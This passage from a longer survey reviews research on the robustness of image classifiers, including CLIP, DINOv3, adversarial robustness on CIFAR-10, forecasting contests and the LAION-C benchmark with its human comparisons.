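
Noisy Student still used ImageNet's classes. In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, which it had trained on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the method and its results.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a caption. In training, the networks receive a large batch of pictures with their captions shuffled together and have to work out which belong to each other. If s(i, j) is the similarity between the numbers for picture i and caption j, the model's probability that they match is

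p(j | i) = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / sum over all captions k of exp(s(i, k) / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the model separates close matches from distant ones. Training raises the probability of the true caption for each picture, and of the true picture for each caption.

The model can classify pictures without being trained on ImageNet. A developer writes a caption such as "a photo of a cheeseburger" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the model picks the caption most similar to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

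The best zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-101, but was far more accurate under natural distribution shifts. ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on seven naturally shifted test sets as on ImageNet. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

CLIP's gain in robustness was clear even on ImageNetV2. A small CLIP model scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNetV2. The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts an ImageNetV2 score of 50.2% for this model, so the model's effective robustness is almost 6 points. The best earlier model trained on extra data had gained about 1 point.

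A small part of CLIP's advantage comes from being able to use any class name. One of the video test sets has a class "person", which ImageNet lacks, so earlier researchers had to count a standard model as correct if it predicted "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". With CLIP, a developer can use "person" as the class name. Matching the class names to each test set added 5 points to average effective robustness, with most of the gain coming from a few sets.

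However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models. Augmentation, by contrast, had produced large gains on corruptions but small ones on most natural shifts.

### How fine-tuning reduces CLIP's robustness

Radford and colleagues next used the labelled ImageNet training pictures to train a final layer that combines CLIP's features into a score for each of 1,000 classes. They left CLIP's own weights unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the shifted pictures fell slightly.

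| Test set | Change after fitting to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points |
| ImageNetV2 | clear increase |
| Two video test sets | no significant change |
| ImageNet-A | −1.9 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −2.8 points |
| ObjectNet | −3.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | −4.7 points |

Fitting CLIP to ImageNet removed nearly all of its effective robustness, although its accuracy on shifted pictures barely changed. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, and a standard model with 85.4% does much better on shifted pictures than one with 76.2%, so the fitted CLIP was compared with a higher baseline.

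Radford and colleagues wrote that they had no confident answer for why the 9.2-point gain didn't carry over, but suggested that the new layer might rely on patterns that hold only in ImageNet. For example, if most ImageNet cheeseburgers came with fries, a classifier could gain accuracy by giving weight to fries. This would also help on ImageNetV2, which was collected in nearly the same way, but not with a plastic burger on a shelf. The results follow this pattern, with a gain on ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet, and the largest loss on renditions.

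The loss was gradual. With 16 labelled examples per class, the fitted classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was already less robust, and more examples reduced its robustness advantage further. Andreassen and colleagues later found a similar steady decline when developers fine-tune a whole network. But *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that models trained on several web collections kept a significant part of their robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

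Developers therefore have to choose whether to fit a model to pictures from one setting, which improves its performance there but may slightly reduce it elsewhere. A test that uses only pictures from that setting will not detect any loss elsewhere.

### Captions or pictures?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that its results didn't show what had made it robust. It was trained on more images and different ones, with captions instead of labels and a new loss function, and it used written prompts at test time. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested these possible explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

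The number of training images was the easiest explanation to rule out. Taori et al. and Miller et al. had already shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves the model on the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues traced 463,622 labeled ImageNet training pictures back to Flickr and recovered the photographers' titles, descriptions and tags to use as captions. This text contained the name of the class for 94% of the pictures. They trained one model on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the labels of the same pictures. Both followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model from CLIP's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

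Next, the researchers removed the captions from YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the pictures alone by having it match differently altered copies of the same picture. Then they fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The resulting model had about the same effective robustness as a model trained with CLIP on all 15 million captioned pictures. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted pictures, while the CLIP model scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

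Prompt wording affected accuracy, but none of more than a hundred variations, including some with random words, raised effective robustness without making the model worse overall. Training on ImageNet images with losses similar to CLIP's also had little or no effect on robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training pictures accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use a varied collection without paying anyone to label it. The experiments used small models with low accuracy, so captions could still matter more at a larger scale. But the match between the two YFCC models is hard to explain if language is the main cause. *Interpreting CLIP* likewise reports robust models from six web collections but none from captioned ImageNet pictures.

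### Removing training pictures that resemble the tests

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, the reason might simply be that the web contains images like those in the tests. ImageNet-Sketch is a distribution shift for a model trained only on photographs, but a web-scale dataset contains many sketches.

Radford and colleagues had checked their training data for copies of test images. The median overlap across 35 test sets was 2.2%, and the overlap raised the overall score by more than 0.1 points on only seven of them. But a training image can help a model without being a copy of a test image. For example, a different sketch of a burger in the same style would also help.

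Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP without such pictures. They used a public web collection, LAION, cut down to about 200 million pictures by removing near-repeats, and added ImageNet's training pictures. A trained CLIP model measured the similarity s between pictures. For each test picture t, they removed every web picture x that was closer to it than anything in ImageNet:

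remove x if s(t, x) > the largest s(t, z) over all ImageNet training pictures z

After this, the web collection was no closer to the test than ImageNet is. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models trained on the remaining data.

| Web pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
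| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

Accuracy on sketches fell by about 5 points. CLIP still kept roughly 85% of its advantage over a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy, which would get only about 14% of the sketches right. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's advantage but are not the main reason for it.

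However, the procedure removed only particular sketches, so the training data still included the style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random web pictures and 12,000 test pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of the collection, and set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural or as renditions would be correctly classified.

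At least 7.9% of the web pictures, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. Even after the 2023 experiment's cleaning, at least 6.4% of its collection, about 12 million pictures, were still renditions. CLIP did significantly worse on renditions when it was trained only on the 57 million pictures that the classifier labeled as natural. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new kinds of pictures.

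That wording is a little strong, but the two experiments are consistent. A model trained on sketches of many other things can recognize a sketch of a burger even if no similar sketch was in its training set, while a model trained on hardly any sketches has much more trouble. Web-scale training seems to help largely by including more kinds of pictures, and it helps less with kinds that are still rare in the training data. For example, Radford and colleagues found almost nothing like handwritten digits in CLIP's training pictures, and zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of the digits correctly, fewer than a simple statistical model working from the raw pixels.

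The gain in robustness is real for a developer whose images resemble ones common on the web, whatever its cause. But scores on sketches and renditions are weak evidence of how well a model will handle images from a new type of microscope or factory camera.

The explanation is also less complete for other natural shifts. Removing close matches to ObjectNet or ImageNet-A took out fewer than 300,000 pictures and changed accuracy by less than a point. ObjectNet's photographs can't have been in CLIP's training collection because they are newer than it. Nobody has repeated the 2024 experiment for these two test sets, and it would be difficult because pictures like those in ImageNet-A don't share a style that a classifier could pick out.

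### The narrowing gap to people

In experiments in 2018, people recognized noisy and blurred pictures much better than networks did. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with newer models. The study compared 90 people, tested in a laboratory over 85,120 trials, with 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve of the sets came from the 2018 experiments, and the others included sketches, silhouettes and pictures in the style of paintings.

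The best models now matched or beat people on most of the 17 test sets. Training set size had the largest effect. Conventional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did better than a small vision transformer trained on about 1 million. Architecture also helped, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures beat the human average across all 17 sets. Adversarial training again made models worse at handling random damage to pictures. Turning a picture by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of adversarially trained models by 50%.

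As in 2018, people saw each picture only briefly, so the result shows that models caught up with human vision at a glance.

Models also still failed on different pictures from people. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of pictures, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, even if they never make the same mistake. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues therefore corrected for the agreement that chance would produce:

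error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two observers, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. If they agree on 93% of pictures, their error consistency is (0.93 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.26. The models' mistakes were much more consistent with each other than with people's mistakes, even when the models were built and trained very differently. More training data narrowed this gap on some sets of pictures but not others. A model that matches average human accuracy may therefore still be unreliable on pictures that people find easy.

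### DINOv2, DINOv3 and current scores

Meta's DINO models learn from pictures without labels or captions. They learn to produce matching features for different views of the same picture. To test such a model, researchers usually freeze it and fit only a final layer to ImageNet, as Radford and colleagues did with CLIP.

DINOv2's developers reported an mCE of 28.2 in 2023, almost the same as Noisy Student's several years earlier. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports 24.1 for DINOv2 when retested on images 448 pixels wide, and 19.6 for the paper's own model, DINOv3, which has 7 billion parameters.

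The table gives their results for frozen models. SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and EVA-CLIP learned from captioned images, while Web-DINO learned from images alone. All columns except mCE show accuracy.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP, 18 billion parameters | 87.9% | 79.3% | 33.0 | 81.6% | 85.2% | 71.9% |
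| Web-DINO, 7 billion parameters | 85.9% | 77.1% | 31.2 | 71.6% | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 30.0 | 84.6% | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 24.1 | 81.7% | 81.1% | 66.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 22.7 | 89.0% | 92.2% | 80.2% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 19.6 | 86.9% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

DINOv3's mCE corresponds to errors on about 15% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 11.6% of the clean ones, so corruption lowers its accuracy by only about 4 points. Some of the improvement over Noisy Student may come from DINOv3's use of larger pictures, 512 pixels wide, since going from 224 to 299 pixels had already lowered EfficientNet-L2's mCE by 5 points. Picture size can't explain the differences within the table, though, because Siméoni and colleagues adjusted the size to give every model the same number of patches.

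Size alone doesn't explain these results either. EVA-CLIP is more than twice as large as DINOv3 and has the worst mCE in the table. Web-DINO is as large as DINOv3 and also learned without captions, but it scored 15 points lower on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The choice of training images and the details of training evidently still matter a lot at this scale.

DINOv3 also weakens the case that captions are the source of robustness. It had the best score on corruptions and came within about a point of the best caption-trained model on renditions (ImageNet-R) and ObjectNet. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, accuracy on ordinary pictures (ImageNet) rose by only about 1 point, while accuracy on shifted pictures rose by 10 points on ImageNet-R and nearly 13 on ObjectNet.

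The same held for finding objects in images, which is harder than naming them. A detector built on a frozen DINOv3 scored 65.6 on COCO, a standard detection test, and 66.4 on COCO-O, which has the same classes under six kinds of distribution shift.

On ImageNet-R, the best scores come from models trained on JFT's labelled images. One of these, ViT-22B, reached 94.3% under a slightly different test procedure. It scored 83.8% on ImageNet-A and 74.3% on ObjectNet, behind the newer models. *PoseBench*, a test of vision models from November 2026, still ends its history of the DINO line with DINOv3.

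These scores leave little room for improvement on most of the older tests. Perception Encoder's 89.0% on ImageNet-A is about equal to the researchers' estimate of human accuracy, on pictures that nearly every network misclassified in 2019. ObjectNet leaves the most room, as even the best of these models gets one picture in five wrong. Corruption now lowers accuracy on ImageNet-C so little that researchers have begun to build tests with stranger distortions, such as LAION-C.

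## 2021 to 2025: a forecast of robustness progress and its outcome

Machine-learning researchers rarely publish numerical predictions about their field, as the AI blog Planned Obsolescence has noted. One of the few forecasts that cover image classifiers came from a contest that Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group started in August 2021. Contestants predicted the best scores on four AI benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the first year, the robustness benchmark was the only one on which the result fell short of the forecast.

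### How the contest worked

The forecasters made their predictions on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. For each benchmark and year, they gave a probability distribution over possible scores. Hypermind paid them using a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report what they believe. Forecasters earn little if they put all their probability on a narrow range and the result falls outside it, or if they spread it over every possible score.

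The financial incentives were modest, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark for 60 to 70 participants over all four years, or about $20 per person for each yearly forecast. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some forecasts were narrower than the forecasters wanted.

Three of the benchmarks measured general capabilities. MATH contains competition problems for strong high school students, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and Something Something v2 contains short videos of actions that a model has to recognize. The fourth benchmark measured adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10.

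### The robustness benchmark

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each stored as three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. In the benchmark, an attacker may change each of these 3,072 numbers by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under every allowed change.

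Nobody can try every possible change δ, so researchers search for harmful ones. The usual attack starts from a small random change. For each of the 3,072 numbers, it calculates whether a higher or a lower value would increase the classifier's loss L. It then moves the number a small step α in that direction and cuts off anything beyond the limit:

next δ = clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of L at x + δ))

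Adversarial training, the main defence, runs a short version of this attack on the training pictures.

A failed search doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, so a model's measured robust accuracy can fall when someone finds a better attack. RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, also invites outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models. These attacks have lowered some scores a lot. One model from 2021 scores 71.3% under AutoAttack, but only 64.2% when the attacker also uses pictures designed to fool a closely related model. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2%.

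### Outcomes from 2022 to 2025

The table compares the forecasters' central estimates for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The robustness result was towards the edge of their distribution, but they had given it a reasonable probability.

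The record was already 66.6% when the contest opened, set by a model from March 2021. The forecasters expected it to rise by 3.8 points in less than a year, but it did not rise at all.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, scored the next round of forecasts for MATH and MMLU but not for robustness. Based on the dates on RobustBench's entries, the robustness record was 70.7% on 30 June 2023 and 73.7% on 30 June 2024, and it was still 73.7% a year later. Researchers did not reach the level forecast for June 2022 until February 2023, about seven months late.

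The first forecast implied a gain of slightly more than 4 points a year. At that pace, the record would have reached about 75% in 2023, 79% in 2024 and 83% in 2025. (These are not the forecasters' own predictions for those years.) The leaderboard record was about 4 points below these figures in 2023, 5 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

Scores on MATH and MMLU kept rising much faster. In the year to June 2023, the best MATH score rose from 50.3% to 69.6% and the best MMLU score from 67.5% to 86.4%. Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated MMLU, and Steinhardt ranked them last among the groups he compared. They were evidently not very good at predicting AI benchmarks, but general pessimism can't explain their mistakes, since they were too optimistic about robustness.

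### The record from 2018 to 2026

The first adversarially trained model on the leaderboard dates from 2018. The table shows how the record has changed since then and the main new ingredient at each step.

| Date | New ingredient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with a multi-step attack | 44.0% |
| Mid-2019 | Pretraining on other pictures | 54.9% |
| Late 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 59.5% |
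| October 2020 | Larger networks and tuned training | 65.9% |
| March 2021 | Better data augmentation | 66.6% |
| February 2023 | 50 million computer-generated pictures | 70.7% |
| August 2023 | A redesigned convolutional network | 71.1% |
| April 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 73.7% |

The scores for 2018 and 2019 come from later retests, because AutoAttack appeared only in 2020. The record rose by more than 22 points in the first three years and by 7 in the next three. By August 2021, it had risen nearly 12 points in two years, so expecting another 4 was not unreasonable, although the most recent increase was less than a point.

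Generated pictures accounted for much of the later progress. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, too few for adversarial training, but image generators can supply millions more. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on the original pictures alone, and it classified 56.9% of pictures correctly under an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. Accuracy rose to 73.8% when they trained it on nine generated pictures for every original one.

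A larger transformer from the same study reached 75.0% under AutoAttack, 1.3 points above the leaderboard's record, but RobustBench had not listed it by April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the April 2024 model as first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in this part of the leaderboard in July 2026, none newer than 2024. Another leaderboard entry scored higher under AutoAttack, at 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

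The leaderboard therefore slightly understates progress since 2024. Researchers may be submitting fewer models, and some have probably moved on to other problems. But even counting the transformer, the record rose by only about 8 points in the four years of the contest.

### How far more computing power can go

Most of the record-setting models were large and expensive to train. Two studies asked how much further the same approach could go.

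Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the loss function, the number of attack steps in training and the use of generated pictures. Then they took the best model at each level of computation and fitted a curve:

robust accuracy = C × computation^0.01

The exponent is so small that ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model's accuracy would rise from 60% to 61.4%, while its training would use almost nine times as much electricity.

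Taken literally, the curve implies that getting from 60% to 71% requires about 20 million times as much computation. Other researchers had already reached 71% with far less computation, so the curve can't describe everything a developer could do. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated pictures, while the record holders used 50 million, and they noted that accuracy grew faster with computation when models had this extra data. They also got only 59.9% when they followed the published recipe for a model reported to reach 63.6%. Their results are still good evidence that larger networks and longer training achieve little without more pictures.

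Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, included the number and quality of the pictures. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E.

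The formula implied that developers should increase N and D at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder had trained too large a network on too few images. With the same computing budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size and raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. With a larger budget, they reached 73.7%, which is still the highest score on the leaderboard.

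The long-term projection was much less encouraging. Even with unlimited generated pictures as good as real ones, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Matching people would take roughly 10^30 operations, up to a billion times as many as the record model used. Running them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. If people would have classified all the remaining pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%. In some pictures, the attack had hidden the object or made it look like a different class than its label.

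They judged 727 of the pictures invalid for this reason. Without those pictures, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. On either version of the test, the model is about 17 points behind people.

The close match between the projected ceiling and the human score is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. The human score comes from three members of the research team and assumes they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures. The attacks were designed to fool the model, and attacks designed to fool these people might have lowered their scores further. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the experiments behind it, which all used one family of convolutional networks. Wu and colleagues' transformer, a different architecture, beat the record, although raising the score from 71.3% to 75.0% took a larger network and five times as many passes through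 the data.

Developers can also add computing power when a model answers instead of when it trains. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that multimodal models, which take both pictures and text, resisted attacks better when they used more computation per answer. The benefit was larger for models that had already received some adversarial training. Neither scaling study covers this approach, so their projections don't rule out faster progress from it.

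### Adversarial robustness and ordinary distribution shift

The CIFAR-10 adversarial results are a poor guide to progress on fog, new cameras or unfamiliar styles. As classifiers became more accurate in general, they also improved almost automatically on new photographs like those in ImageNetV2. General accuracy alone does not help on the adversarial benchmark. An ordinary network, ranked last on RobustBench, classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

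Methods that make models more robust to adversarial attacks often don't help with ordinary distribution shift, and vice versa. For example, adversarial training made ResNet-50 worse on corrupted pictures. Web-scale training kept improving robustness to ordinary distribution shift, while the record for adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slowly.

Steinhardt found the first year's results somewhat worrying because they suggested that capabilities were improving quickly while safety properties improved slowly. One benchmark over one year was weak evidence for this. Accuracy on the other vision benchmark, Something Something v2, exceeded the forecast by only 2.3 points, so part of the contrast was between language and vision models. MATH accuracy also started at 6.9%, which left far more room for improvement than the robustness benchmark's 66.6%.

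The following years strengthened his case as it applies to adversarial robustness. By 2025, the best models had nearly solved MATH, while the robustness record on CIFAR-10 was still about 15 points below estimated human accuracy. But robustness to ordinary distribution shift is also a safety property, and it improved along with general capabilities. The contest supports the narrower conclusion that robustness lags behind capabilities when an opponent can search for a model's weaknesses.

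### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has several questions about image recognition, most of them about ordinary accuracy. In *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, 48 forecasters predicted 87% for January 2022, and the result was 88.3%. A longer-running question, *What will the be the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet* (2020), covers several later dates and is due to resolve on 13 December 2026. Metaculus (2021) gives median forecasts of 91.9% for December 2024 and 93.7% for December 2026.

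A forecast like this implies a rough forecast for a natural shift. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted, 93.7% on ImageNet corresponds to 83.8% on ImageNetV2. Models trained on web-scale data tend to do better than the line predicts, so 83.8% is probably a little low for a model that accurate. The best models in the DINOv3 comparison scored 81.6% on ImageNetV2.

Only one of the questions, Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019), is about robustness itself. It concerns an opponent who isn't limited to small changes in pixel values. The opponent could rotate a picture, or photograph a plastic cheeseburger through a fogged-up window, as long as people could still tell what the picture showed. This covers many ordinary distribution shifts, but it is much more demanding than ImageNet-C or ObjectNet because the opponent picks the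 worst case.

In December 2024, the median date on Metaculus was 25 August 2026. It was 21 September 2026 in a version from 2025. By June 2026, the median was 13 November 2027, nearly 15 months later than the December 2024 estimate.

These dates deserve little weight. Only 78 people have made a forecast since the question opened in 2019, and many seem not to have updated theirs. In December 2024, the combined forecast gave a 25% chance that the problem had been solved by 29 July 2024, although the question was still open.

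## 2025 and 2026: new tests after the old ones stopped separating models

By 2025, ImageNet-C was saturated, meaning the best classifiers scored too similarly for it to separate them. Models trained on web pictures had also seen similar corruptions in training, so a good score no longer showed that a model could handle new kinds of corruption.

Li and colleagues published LAION-C in June 2025 to avoid this problem. They named it after the LAION web collection and designed distortions that should be rare even there.

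### How unfamiliar LAION-C is

Li and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar to web-trained models and LAION-C much less so. For the simplest, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression.

They also compared models on the same 16 classes in both tests, and found that scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C.

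Finally, they measured how far each test lies from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A CLIP model turns every picture into a list of features, and the FID compares the averages μ and the covariances Σ of those features in two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

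The comparison of scores is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. Covering most of an object would make it hard to recognize in any picture. The FID is better evidence, but it compares whole collections of images, so it can't rule out that the web contains some similar pictures. Photo mosaics and glitch art, for example, are easy to find online. Still, the search and the FID make it likely that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to web-trained models.

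### The six distortions

| Distortion | What the program does to a picture |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each small tile with another photograph of similar average colour |
| Glitched | Shifts random blocks sideways and moves the colour channels apart |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other shapes |
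| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Makes the squares of a 14 × 14 grid alternately lighter and darker |

Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues set the strongest so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer did no better than chance. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, because people can't choose among 1,000 classes in an experiment. With 273 pictures per broad class, the test has 131,040 distorted pictures.

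Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models. They also ran two multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of the test. The best vision model, a very large transformer called EVA-G, got 67.5% of the distorted pictures right, while a ResNet-50 got 19.9%. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, EVA-G and the ResNet-50 are less than 9 percentage points apart.

The new test widens the gaps between models' scores more than it changes their ranking. Across 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models ranked in the same order on both.

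### The laboratory comparison with people

Nineteen students each judged 600 distorted pictures, for 11,400 trials in all. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The students had practised on clean pictures and on other distortions, and earned a small bonus for high scores. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so about six students judged each distortion.

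The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. For each distortion, the "best model" is the most accurate of the 16 vision models with detailed scores.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
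| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |

The best person beat all of these models on Mosaic and roughly tied with the best of them on Glitched and Vertical Lines. When the Vertical Lines distortion was strongest, people beat every model. On the other three distortions, the best models were far ahead.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, and call this a "paradigm shift". In the earlier laboratory comparisons, humans were clearly ahead of models in 2018 and roughly equal to them in 2021.

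The models' lead over people depends heavily on which distortions are tested. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, EVA-G averages 57.7%, only slightly above the average person's 55.1% and below the best people's 64.0%. On the other three distortions, EVA-G averages 77.2% and the average person 38.8%.

The models may also have won partly by using the background. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suggest that models still classify some of these pictures from the surroundings. The vision models had all trained on ImageNet photographs, so unlike the students, they could have learned which surroundings go with which classes in that collection. Having only 16 broad classes makes this easier, since a patch of open water may be enough to choose "boat" over "chair" but not to tell many kinds of boat apart. This skill may not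 help when an object is in an unusual place.

Time pressure explains less here than in the older experiments, which showed each picture for a fifth of a second. People had 2.5 seconds, long enough to look around the picture, but they couldn't enlarge it or return to it later.

Choosing the best model separately for each distortion favors the models, but EVA-G alone still scored 20 points above the average person over the whole test. It also scored 12 points above the combined score from taking the best person on each distortion (55.2%). Seven of the 16 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did better than the average person.

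People still have an advantage on some older distortions. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the human data from 2021 and found that people often outperform models on strongly blurred pictures. It is therefore fair to say that the best models match people on average across this set of distortions, but not on every distortion.

### Models still make different mistakes

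Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, the degree to which models and people fail on the same pictures more than chance would predict. The values were mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same range as in 2021. They concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more like people.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give these numbers a more concrete meaning. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's answer with probability p and otherwise answers independently. Their error consistency then equals p, so a model that copied 30% of a person's answers would score 0.3.

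This reading fails when the two differ in accuracy, because then they can't agree on every picture. LAION-C has an extreme case. EVA-G gets 97.2% of the checkerboard pictures right and the average person 53.1%. Even if EVA-G's few mistakes all fell on pictures that people also got wrong, the two would agree on only 55.9% of pictures. Chance agreement is already 52.9%, so the highest possible error consistency is

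(0.559 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) ≈ 0.06

A low value here mostly reflects the model's higher accuracy, and says little about how it recognizes things.

The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 data. They criticized several papers for omitting these intervals, including LAION-C, which two of them had worked on. When they recalculated the 2021 results with intervals, the data still supported a gap between people and machines but no longer supported many of the differences between models.

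LAION-C lacks one comparison that would help. Each picture has an answer from only one person, so nobody can tell how well people agree with each other on it. The 2021 data do allow this. Xu and colleagues first ranked the distortions by how hard they are for people:

difficulty score = (average logit accuracy on distorted pictures − average on undistorted ones) / standard deviation on undistorted ones

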